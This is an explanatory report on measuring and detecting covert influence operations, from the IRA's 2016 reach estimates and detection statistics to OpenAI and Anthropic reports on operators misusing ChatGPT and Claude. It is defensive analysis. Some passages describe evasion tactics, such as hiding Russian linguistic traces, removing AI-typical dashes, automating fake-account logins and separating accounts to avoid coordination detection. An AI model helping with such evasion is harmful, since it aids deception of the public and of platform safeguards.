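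Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight political issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Unlike the Microsoft team, they also calculated which effect sizes their data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size researchers usually consider small.

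For voting, the best estimate was that exposure had reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a reduction of 1.15 points to an increase of 0.78. A large effect is therefore very unlikely, but a small effect could have mattered in a very close state such as Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points. To win the election, Clinton would also have needed other states, where the margins were larger.

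The people most exposed to the tweets were so few, and tended to be such strong Republicans, that the study provides little evidence of how undecided voters would have responded to the same tweets. It also doesn't cover Facebook or Instagram. The researchers thought the campaign's largest effect might have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded.

### Why 126 million people and one in 40,000 can both be right

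The most often quoted figure for the campaign's reach, 126 million people, comes from Facebook's general counsel. Stretch (2017), in *Testimony of Colin Stretch*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Facebook had placed posts from IRA pages directly in the feeds of about 29 million people between 2015 and 2017. Other people had then shared, liked or followed the posts. Including everyone who might have received a post as a result, the company estimated that "approximately 126 million people may have been served" IRA content at some point. PBS pointed out that many of them may never have seen it, because they did not log in at the right time or scrolled past it.

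Stretch also testified that IRA content made up about one in 23,000 items in people's feeds. An American user received about 220 items a day, so an average user would have received an IRA post about once every 105 days.

The one-in-40,000 figure is much smaller because it measures clicks instead of posts in a feed, and covers a single day instead of more than two years. The two figures can both be true of the same campaign. Suppose that over 200 days, Facebook places one IRA post in the feed of each of a town's 40,000 residents, and one post in 200 leads to a click. The campaign has then reached everyone in town but received only 200 clicks, or one a day, so on an average day one resident in 40,000 has clicked.

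The figures also cover different services and devices. Unlike the browser data, Facebook's estimate included phone users and unadvertised posts from IRA pages, but it left out Twitter.

Estimates for the other platforms are also hard to compare. Fortune (2017) reported Facebook's estimate that about 20 million Americans might have seen Russian content on Instagram. Twitter counted 288 million views in roughly the ten weeks around the election, but one person could account for many of them. Eady and colleagues estimated the number of people at 32 million by applying the share of their respondents who had at least one Russian tweet in their timelines, 63 percent, to the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter.

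| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million people | Saw at least one IRA ad | 2015–2017 | Stretch |
| 29 million people | Received a post directly from an IRA page on Facebook | 2015–2017 | Stretch |
| 126 million people | May have received an IRA post on Facebook, directly or through others | 2015–2017 | Stretch |
| 20 million people | May have seen Russian content on Instagram | Up to 2017 | Fortune |
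| 288 million views | Times people viewed content from Russian accounts on Twitter | September–November 2016 | Twitter, in Eady and colleagues |
| 32 million people | Could have seen an IRA tweet | Eight months before the election | Eady and colleagues |
| 1 in 40,000 users | Clicked on IRA content | Average day, January–August 2017 | Spangher and colleagues |

Which platform ranks first also depends on the measure. Facebook estimated that the IRA reached about six times as many people on Facebook as on Instagram. But DiResta and colleagues counted about 187 million likes, comments and other engagements on Instagram and 77 million on Facebook. They thought Facebook's estimate for Instagram might be too low, or that the IRA might have paid for some of the engagement.

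Reports are also inconsistent about what some numbers measure. DiResta and colleagues wrote that the IRA reached 1.4 million Twitter users, whereas Eady and colleagues give 1.4 million as the number of times people liked, retweeted or replied to its content. Howard and colleagues wrote in their summary that over 30 million users had shared IRA posts. Their data show just under 31 million shares on Facebook, and they explain elsewhere that they could not tell how many different people made them.

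## From tracing a known campaign to finding an unknown one

Spangher and colleagues could count clicks on IRA content only because others had already identified the IRA's accounts. In 2020 the team acknowledged that they relied on Facebook's and Twitter's methods for finding the accounts and lacked the data to repeat that work. Their preprint presents the study as a demonstration that researchers can "track and understand" such campaigns by combining data from several services. The results support that, but the study measured a known campaign, and the browser log alone would have been little help in detecting an unknown one. The log contained clicks on @TEN_GOP's tweets, but without the list from Congress, they would have looked like visits to any other popular conservative account.

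### Expanding a seed list

Investigators often use seed expansion to get from known accounts to unknown ones. They start with a seed, which is a known item such as an account, and search other records for one of its details, such as a username or phone number. They treat anything else with that detail as a candidate, which they check because two accounts can share a detail for innocent reasons. If the candidate passes, they add it to the seeds and search again.

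In 2017, Twitter searched for IRA accounts by starting from about 450 accounts that Facebook had shared from its own review. According to Twitter's *Update Russian Interference in 2016 Election Bots and Misinformation*, 22 of them had corresponding accounts on Twitter, and those led to 179 more. Gizmodo's *Twitter links nearly 200 accounts to Russian propaganda* quotes Senator Mark Warner, who called Twitter's briefing "inadequate on almost every level" and was disappointed that the search had stemmed largely from Facebook's information. That reliance was a real weakness, because the search could not find an IRA account that had no traceable connection to any of the 450.

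Usernames helped link Tumblr blogs to the IRA. BuzzFeed News and the researcher Jonathan Albright compared blogs there with the Twitter handles that Congress had received. The blog 4mysquad had the same name and profile picture as the IRA's @4mysquad, whose Twitter biography linked to the blog. The evidence against another blog, lagonegirl, was weaker because its name only resembled the IRA handle @lagonehoe, but it and 4mysquad consistently reposted each other's material. *Tumblr Confirms That Russian Trolls Spread Misinformation On Its Service* (Vanian, 2018) reported that Tumblr later confirmed finding 84 IRA accounts, far more than BuzzFeed News had named.

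An account's name is also unreliable evidence of who runs it. The Tumblr blog dontshootus, which CNN had linked to the IRA, later carried pro-Palestinian posts. Tumblr may have removed the original blog and let someone else claim the name, but it would not tell CNN whether the owner had changed.

Two parts of an operation can look related or unrelated depending on the key used to join their data. A search for shared links would barely have connected the IRA's Facebook ads with its tweets, but a search for names like "BlackMattersUS" could have. The name search would also have failed if IRA staff had given every account an unrelated name.

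Expansion from known accounts stops when the remaining candidates share nothing distinctive with them. In 2019 Twitter disclosed 418 accounts that mostly seemed to come from Russia and often behaved like earlier IRA accounts, but it could not definitively attribute them to the IRA. Similar behaviour is a weak key for linking accounts because other groups can behave the same way.

Someone also has to supply the first seed. Twitter began investigating an Iranian network in August 2018 after another company warned it about suspicious activity, and later suspended 2,617 additional accounts.

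### Weighing several weak signals

When no single detail settles whether an account belongs to an operation, an investigator can combine several using Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each signal

The prior odds are the odds that an account belongs to the operation before anyone looks at the signals. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of the operation's accounts that have the signal, divided by the share of genuine accounts that have it.

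In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) studied about 450,000 accounts that had tweeted about Xinjiang, a region of China, in early 2021. About 0.3 percent belonged to two Chinese operations that Twitter had identified, so the prior odds were about 1 to 332. In the larger operation, 98 percent of accounts had no profile description, compared with 21 percent of other accounts, a likelihood ratio of 4.7. Ninety-three percent of the operation's accounts used the hashtag #xinjiang, compared with 12 percent of the others, a ratio of 7.75.

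The odds rise to about 1 to 9 for an account with both signals, so about nine in ten such accounts would still be genuine.

A rarer hashtag, #unhumanrightscouncil, is much stronger evidence. Six percent of the operation's accounts used it, compared with 0.003 percent of the others, a ratio of 2,000. Its use alone raises the probability that an account belongs to the operation to about 86 percent, although the ratio is imprecise because 0.003 percent is only a dozen or so accounts. An investigator who relied on this hashtag would miss the 94 percent of the operation's accounts that never used it.

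The absence of a signal can also matter. Only 2 percent of the operation's accounts had a profile description, so finding one lowers the odds that an account belongs to the operation by a factor of about 40.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. Among genuine accounts, for example, those without a description must be just as likely as the rest to use #xinjiang. If the signals are correlated, the investigator has to calculate the second ratio using only accounts that have the first signal.

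This mistake could easily have harmed a technology consultant in Brooklyn whom BuzzFeed News interviewed. He ran a Tumblr blog called alwaysbewoke and followed 4mysquad, whose attacks on Hillary Clinton and praise for Bernie Sanders had not seemed strange to him because he felt the same way. A person with his views might follow an IRA blog, repost its material and write about the same police shootings. The same political outlook explains all three signals, so multiplying their ratios would count it three times.

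The same arithmetic helps when it is unclear whether two records match. In 1969 the statisticians Fellegi and Sunter published a method, now called probabilistic record linkage, for deciding whether records without a common identifier concern the same person. For each detail, the analyst estimates how often it would agree between true matches and how often between unrelated records. The detail's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the first rate to the second, so adding weights is the same as multiplying ratios. The analyst treats pairs with a high total as links and pairs with a low total as non-links, and a person reviews the rest. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016), this rule sends the fewest pairs to review for any chosen error rates.

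Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the same person runs a Twitter account and a Tumblr blog with the same name and profile picture. Using invented rates, if half of true matches share a name and one in 10,000 unrelated pairs do, a shared name is 5,000 times as likely in a true match as in an unrelated pair. If 40 percent of true matches share a picture and one in 10,000 unrelated pairs do, the ratio for the picture is 4,000. Multiplying the two ratios gives 20 million, but this assumes the details are independent. An admirer who copies an account's name may well copy its picture too. If one in ten unrelated pairs with the same name also share a picture, the picture's ratio is only 4 and the product is 20,000, a thousandth of the first result.

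*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that Fellegi and Sunter assumed independence when they estimated these rates. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) mentions later models that allow for correlated details, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) lists newer ways to test the assumption.

### 320 operators among a million accounts

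The greatest obstacle to detection is usually the base rate, the share of all accounts that belong to an operation. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 accounts, an operation runs 320, the number of IRA Twitter accounts in the Microsoft study. A test that detects 90 percent of the operation's accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones would flag 288 of the operation's accounts and 9,997 genuine accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, would be 2.8 percent.

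The same test would be much more precise on a sample with a larger share of operators. *Still Out There* (2019) describes classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort accounts. Its researchers built them to find Russian accounts still active on Twitter. Known IRA accounts made up 1.4 percent of the sample, and at that base rate the imaginary test would have a precision of 56 percent. The test's precision would be much lower on the whole platform, where operators make up a smaller share of accounts.

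If a second test is equally good and independent of the first, flagging only the accounts that fail both catches 259 of the operation's accounts, or 81 percent, and wrongly flags about 100 genuine ones. Precision rises to 72 percent.

Most of that improvement disappears if the tests tend to wrongly flag the same genuine accounts. One test might look for posts at very regular intervals and the other for unusual posting software. Both could flag a small charity because it schedules its posts. In the table below, only the overlap between the tests' false alarms changes. Each test still wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine accounts, and together they still catch 259 of the operation's accounts.

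| Share of the first test's false alarms that also fail the second | Genuine accounts that fail both | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 72% |
| 5% | 500 | 34% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 21% |
| 30% | 2,999 | 8% |

Someone who evaluated each test separately would not notice the difference between the first row and the last. In the last row, failing the second test multiplies the odds by only 3, compared with 90 if the tests were independent.

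The tests can also miss the same operators. If the same 32 accounts escape both tests, the tests together catch 288 accounts instead of 259, but more tests with the same weakness would never find those 32. They could matter more than all the others if one of them were as popular as @TEN_GOP.

Twitter had a similar problem when it searched its advertisers for Russian interference. It told senators in *Sean Edgett's Answers to Questions for the Record* (Edgett, 2018) that it had used a machine-learning model and a manual review of nearly 6,500 accounts. Nine of these accounts had at least one sign of a Russian link and had promoted election-related tweets that broke Twitter's advertising rules. Two belonged to RT, already known as a Russian state broadcaster. The other seven seemed unconnected to one another and had spent a total of $2,282 in 2016.

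### Searching without a seed list

Smith and colleagues also tested whether they could find operations without labelled accounts. They used five weak warning signs: no profile description, fewer than 100 tweets, text that several accounts had repeated, unusual posting software, and more than 100 tweets a day. They picked out 40 hashtags that attracted an unusually large share of accounts with these signs. Finally, a statistical model sorted the accounts into one large group, which the researchers assumed was mostly genuine, and a few small groups with distinctive combinations of signs and hashtags.

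This approach looks for accounts that match in both their traits and their hashtags. Many new users have no profile description, and many people tweet about Xinjiang, but a small group with the same odd mix of traits and hashtags is harder to explain by chance.

The researchers scored the model by its average precision across all thresholds for flagging an account. A perfect ranking of the accounts scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the base rate. They compared the model with a version given the correct labels.

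| Topic | Share of accounts in known operations | Score without labels | Score with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 0.30% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong | 0.21% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| US election debates | 0.053% | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.17% | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The last row covers the IRA, which had 121 of the about 69,800 accounts that tweeted about Black Lives Matter in June 2016. Without labels, the score was 0.13, which was far better than chance but still meant many false alarms. The warning signs alone scored 0.0055, so the IRA's accounts evidently did not look much like new or automated ones. With labels, the same evidence gave a score of 0.49, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding which combinations mattered.

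These results may understate how well detection works, because the researchers counted every account outside Twitter's lists as genuine, including any that belonged to undiscovered operations. But they may also overstate it in the IRA's case. The team collected the other tweets in July 2023, seven years after they were posted, and Twitter had probably removed many spam accounts by then. An analyst watching the topic in 2016 would have had to tell the IRA's accounts apart from those spam accounts too.

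*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) calculates when a hidden group can be detected. The smaller the group and the larger the population around it, the more alike its members' actions must be for the group to be detectable. Below a certain level of similarity, no test can reliably distinguish the group from chance, however much computing power the investigator has.

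Combining signals lowers that level. With M independent, equally strong signals, it falls by a factor of √M, so four signals would halve it. The gain was smaller when Iannucci and colleagues combined seven kinds of action in data on 26 known operations. Pairs of accounts typically had little more than one kind of action in common, and different parts of an operation often did different things.

The search methods nearly always found a group whose members acted more alike than chance would explain, but that group was often not the operation. An unusual cluster therefore justifies further investigation but cannot by itself show that an operation exists.

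### When the list is wrong

Researchers usually judge a detection method by comparing its results with a platform's list, but the list can include genuine users and omit campaign accounts. The first list of 2,752 IRA handles, from 2017, included a few genuine Americans and lacked 1,103 accounts that appeared on the longer 2018 list. Twitter (2018) put the number of newly identified accounts at 1,062. Measured against the later list, the first was more than 99 percent precise but contained only 71 percent of the later list's accounts.

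If researchers had trained a classifier on the first list, they would have labelled the missing IRA accounts as genuine, and the classifier would have learned to associate those accounts' traits with genuine users. Genuine Americans wrongly labelled as IRA staff would have had the opposite effect, but a few among 2,752 accounts would have mattered little.

Accounts missing from the first list can also make a worse detector look better. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 300 genuine accounts. Detector A finds 90 percent of the 3,841 accounts on the later list, while Detector B finds 90 percent of those already on the first list and none of the others.

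| | Precision by the first list | Precision by the later list | Share of the later list found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 66% | 92% | 90% |
| Detector B | 89% | 89% | 64% |

Detector A's precision looks poor on the first list because 993 real IRA accounts count as false alarms. A researcher with only that list would choose detector B, which finds the kind of account Twitter already knew how to find.

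Real data show signs of this bias. Iannucci and colleagues got their best results with simple models that made little allowance for ordinary daily rhythms, which suggests that the known operations were not trying to imitate those rhythms. They thought platforms might be missing operations that hide better, although how the comparison accounts were sampled could also explain the result.

The longer list also had errors. In February 2019 Twitter removed 228 accounts from its public IRA data because it now believed that a group in Venezuela had run them. Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reports that both groups had used the same relatively obscure phone provider to create accounts. Because the provider was obscure, it had looked like a useful key for linking accounts, but the two groups were unrelated.

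The mistake had created a false surge in IRA tweeting in mid-2017, which the Senate Intelligence Committee had displayed at a hearing. Bloomberg News had also reported that copied stories from one partisan website made up as much as 95 percent of the IRA's English-language tweets in October 2017, but the Venezuelan group had posted them. The error probably had little effect on the Microsoft team's click figures, because well-documented IRA accounts such as @TEN_GOP received most of the clicks.

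A real person who is wrongly labelled can lose their account and be publicly accused. Robert Delaware's handle, @RobbyDelaware, was on the list that the House Intelligence Committee released in 2017. In an accompanying memo, the committee described the listed accounts as impersonating American news outlets, parties and political groups. According to Vice's *Twitter re-activated an account*, Twitter told Delaware that it had mistakenly labelled his account as spam, and restored it. Motherboard confirmed his identity by checking his Facebook account and his emails from Twitter. An activist who posts under a false name for safety would find it harder to correct such a mistake, because proving that the account was genuine could mean revealing who ran it.

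## What AI companies' logs show about influence operations

In 2017, social media companies supplied the lists of IRA accounts. An investigator may now get a first seed from the provider logs of a company that runs a commercial language model. These logs are the company's records of its users' accounts, requests and outputs, and nothing like them existed in 2017. An IRA employee's drafts stayed with the agency, whose staff could destroy them, but someone who asks ChatGPT for fifty captions leaves the request and the captions with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

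AI companies' logs record what an operation's writers do, sometimes before they have posted anything, whereas Microsoft's logs recorded what readers did. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a social media company usually notices an operation once its content is circulating, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may notice it during planning. Once the content is live, Anthropic has to rely on public posts, other companies' data and published reporting.

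### What the records contain

Operators who pose as Americans often write their instructions to AI models in their own language. The people behind both campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English. People who read those comments on X could not have seen the Chinese prompts. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), people who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy wrote in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, while Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. They also kept mainland business hours.

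The connection itself is weaker evidence. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, so operators there use virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Innocent users there, such as a student in Moscow who wants help with an essay, must do the same. Because nearly everyone in both groups uses a VPN, the likelihood ratio for this signal is close to 1.

Office paperwork is often much more revealing. Operators ask a model to translate a manager's instructions or edit a report for a superior. MTPR (2025) reported on "Sneer Review", an operation whose staff used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. OpenAI found that the operation's behaviour on social media closely matched the review.

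Most single requests are not enough to prove abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context. Here too, an investigator therefore needs to combine several pieces of evidence or match the logs with something outside them.

### From a suspicious account to public posts

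An AI company can start an investigation from its own checks or from a tip. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", its name for a likely Russian operation in Africa, after a tip from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

The next step is to find the other accounts working with the first. In "Trolling Stone", ChatGPT users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere produced material in Argentine Spanish defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Several of them sometimes wrote comments for the same article. One also asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

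Investigators then search public sites for the text the model produced. One user connected to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, asked for tweets in a single prompt and received seven. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

This method joins records using the generated text as the join key. A search of X for repeated wording would probably have missed the connection, but OpenAI had the whole batch in its logs, where each version matched its own entry.

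The match works best for long or unusual texts, because a comment such as "Well said!" would match comments by thousands of unrelated people. Editing can also prevent an exact match. Operators in Argentina and Africa removed the long dashes that many readers associate with AI writing, which garbled one article on a Ghanaian news site. Investigators could still recognise the article because the rest of the text was intact.

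A match shows that a text passed through a particular ChatGPT account, but not how it reached the account that posted it. OpenAI could not confirm how the Rybar user's comments reached accounts with no declared link to Rybar. Some of those accounts also seemed to post material that OpenAI's models had not written.

Investigators can use their usual methods to expand the search from the matched posts. For example, Facebook shows where the managers of some pages are. One page that carried Trolling Stone's articles gave an editorial address in Argentina, but its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

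### Chinese status reports and Rybar's tweets

OpenAI learned of the largest operation in its February 2026 report through one ChatGPT account, whose user had links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

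The uploaded report included a hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", that the operators said they had launched. OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. In November a more idiomatic version appeared with the same memes. One YouTube channel used both versions, which suggests that the operators had corrected their Japanese. The join key was the rare phrase in the uploaded report. Generated text could not have served as one, because the posts did not seem to come from OpenAI's models.

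The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations". Other reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run AI models including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Investigators could match some claims to public events. For example, one report described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such obituaries were spreading. Investigators had no online evidence to check for other claims, such as one that officers had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident.

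The user reported that one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 percent) received over 300 shares or comments. Staff have reasons to exaggerate when they report to superiors, so this admission of low engagement is more believable than most of their claims of success.

The Rybar case, which OpenAI named "Fish Food", involved much more AI writing. Users generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish for Rybar's own accounts, and comments for seemingly unrelated accounts on X and Telegram. Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user also used ChatGPT to edit a plan for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and to sketch other campaigns there. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign of matching activity on the ground.

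### Two campaigns about American technology

In June 2026 OpenAI described two clusters of accounts that probably operated from China. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" likely belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write comments and edit images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and accounts on X posted these with links to real news stories. The operators also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms. In a report they uploaded, they discussed keeping their accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

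The "Tech and Tariffs" operators asked for English comments and cartoons attacking US trade policy. They wanted the cartoons to show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters, and other requests used the vocabulary of China's public security system. OpenAI could not determine which institution the users worked for.

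Some other X accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI's models had apparently not written those posts, so investigators could not use the company's logs to link them to anyone and relied on the accounts' public behaviour instead. The accounts repeatedly amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. Outside researchers could use this kind of evidence too, but it is weaker than matching a post to text that a model generated.

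OpenAI has a stake in both subjects, since it needs data centres and was itself a target. Many Americans sincerely worry about how data centres affect their bills. OpenAI's logs are evidence of who wrote certain posts, but not of whether the complaint in them is justified.

### The International Burke Institute

An investigation of AI-written posts can also lead to material that no AI company recorded. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes accounts whose users wrote in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They mainly asked for posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The posts appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.

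Most of the posts promoted the institute's website, but OpenAI's models had written none of the articles there. Investigators reviewed 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. An article on Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call that combination of parties the traffic-light coalition, so the text had probably been machine-translated from a Slavic language. The site also had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

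The institute rejected the accusation in a statement responding to a Le Monde article about OpenAI's findings. The statement, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said that the institute "operates in Israel, publishes original research and analytical materials" and maintains a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution".

Anyone can check part of that statement without ChatGPT logs. The misattributed articles contradict its claim about full attribution. Fortune (2026) found that the site listed experts who had died before the institute was founded, and reached an author who had not known the site was using her name. Brandt adds in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that UNICEF denied being a partner, and that the institute's statement did not address this.

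The link to Russia is harder to check because OpenAI's best evidence for it is in the company's account records, though the institute's false claims and the mistranslation support it too. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. Brandt reports that Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI, which is useful outside support. Meta also said that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers on academic hosting sites.

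### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that hid behind invented professionals. One of them, "Dark Clark", is named after Mia Clark, the fictitious head of a Social Research Center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. It hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published seems to have been these hires' own research.

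The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Because the operators discussed the center's staff pay, hiring and firing in these reports, OpenAI concluded that they probably controlled the center, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026).

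They also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the local education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not accept their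 claims of impact without outside evidence.

The "Bogus Bylines" accounts appeared to be in Iran, and their users wrote mainly in Persian. They had ChatGPT refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and draft emails offering the articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI searched for those names and found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The operation also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. OpenAI thought the operation looked like a campaign for hire but could not identify who was behind it.

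### Claude as an editor and a programmer

Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. In one, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. The user also used it to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to score the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Anthropic found this operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

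Anthropic linked this user to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had funded the IRA, also led Wagner. OpenAI noticed that the "Dark Clark" operators asked about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but it did not attribute the operation to Politology. Asking about an organisation is weak evidence of working for it, since a rival or a journalist might ask too.

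In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Claude wrote or rewrote their articles in about 20 languages, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. Every request used the same technical format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links. The sites looked independent but shared one hosting deployment, which let Anthropic connect them to a single Claude account. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

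The operators of a Turkish company's election platform used Claude mainly to build software. Their system managed about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia and let customers choose how many artificial views a politician would receive. Anthropic found a request for a million views for the sitting prime minister. The code was at least as revealing as any post because it included the rules for making new accounts look established before they began political work.

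### AI-written posts and reach

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. In Category One, content stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it has spread further, for example to several platforms, but not to genuine communities there. In Category Three, it reaches multiple communities on multiple platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media pick it up, and in Category Five, celebrities amplify it. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

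| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT or Claude | Where the material appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | Editing status reports | X, YouTube, Pixiv, Blogspot and others | Not rated |
| "Fish Food" (Rybar) | Posts, comments, translations | X, Telegram, websites | Top of Three |
| "Trolling Stone" | Articles and comments | Social media, Argentine news sites | Low Four |
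| "No Bell" | Long articles, social media posts | Facebook, African news sites | Low Four |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Comments, images, work reports | Mainly X | No separate rating |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Comments, cartoons, work reports | X | One |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts and replies | Five social media services | Low Three |
| "Dark Clark" | Internal reports, some forgeries | Latin American and Polish press, social media | Five |
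| "Bogus Bylines", articles | Refining articles, emails to editors | About a dozen online outlets | Four |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Batches of comments | Social media | Two |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Scripts, posts, staff documents | FM radio, Telegram, local news | Four |
| LKM Company | Articles for fake news sites | Its own sites, X | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Software, rewritten news, dossiers | X, a fake news site | Two |

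"Dark Clark" has the highest rating and is the first operation that OpenAI has placed in Category Five. It also seems to have relied less on AI-written posts than any other rated operation. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models for campaign content. But they did use ChatGPT to help with forged documents and audio scripts, and forgeries of this kind provoked some of the fact-checks and official denials that the rating was based on. The operators needed few AI-written texts because each successful fake could lead journalists and officials to repeat the story.

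An influence operation does not gain an audience just by avoiding AI-written text. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi apparently used no posts written by ChatGPT either, and its YouTube videos had at most four views when OpenAI checked.

How content gets to readers explains more of its reach than how operators use AI. The "Bogus Bylines" operators used the same AI system for articles and comments, but the articles were rated two categories higher because editors or website hosts published them. Of the six tweets from the Rybar batch, the most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, but all came from one prompt, so differences in how the operator used AI cannot explain the gap.

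Anthropic found a similar contrast on a larger scale. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles and attracted little visible engagement, whereas the material for Radio Lengo Songo, an established station, aired daily.

The ratings exaggerate this pattern somewhat, because the scale defines Category Four by media coverage. The categories measure how far content spreads from one kind of venue to another, which can differ a lot from how many people read it. "Trolling Stone" reached Category Four when regional news sites ran some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. Rybar stayed in Category Three despite the tweet with 150,000 views. Some placements were also easy to get. Bot Mutiny reports that one of the Iranian personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

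Even a large readership would not show that anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion unsettled. AI providers' logs are direct evidence of production, but they contain no data on readers. A study of persuasion would therefore have to join them with data such as the 2017 browser logs or the surveys that Eady and colleagues used.

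### Missing operators and missing logs

Outsiders cannot repeat either company's searches, but they can inspect the posts, websites and account names that the companies publish. Anthropic's list for the LKM network also includes the identifier of the shared hosting deployment. Outsiders still have to trust the company about which account was used to write a text, what language the user wrote in, and whether the same user made any requests that suggested an innocent explanation.

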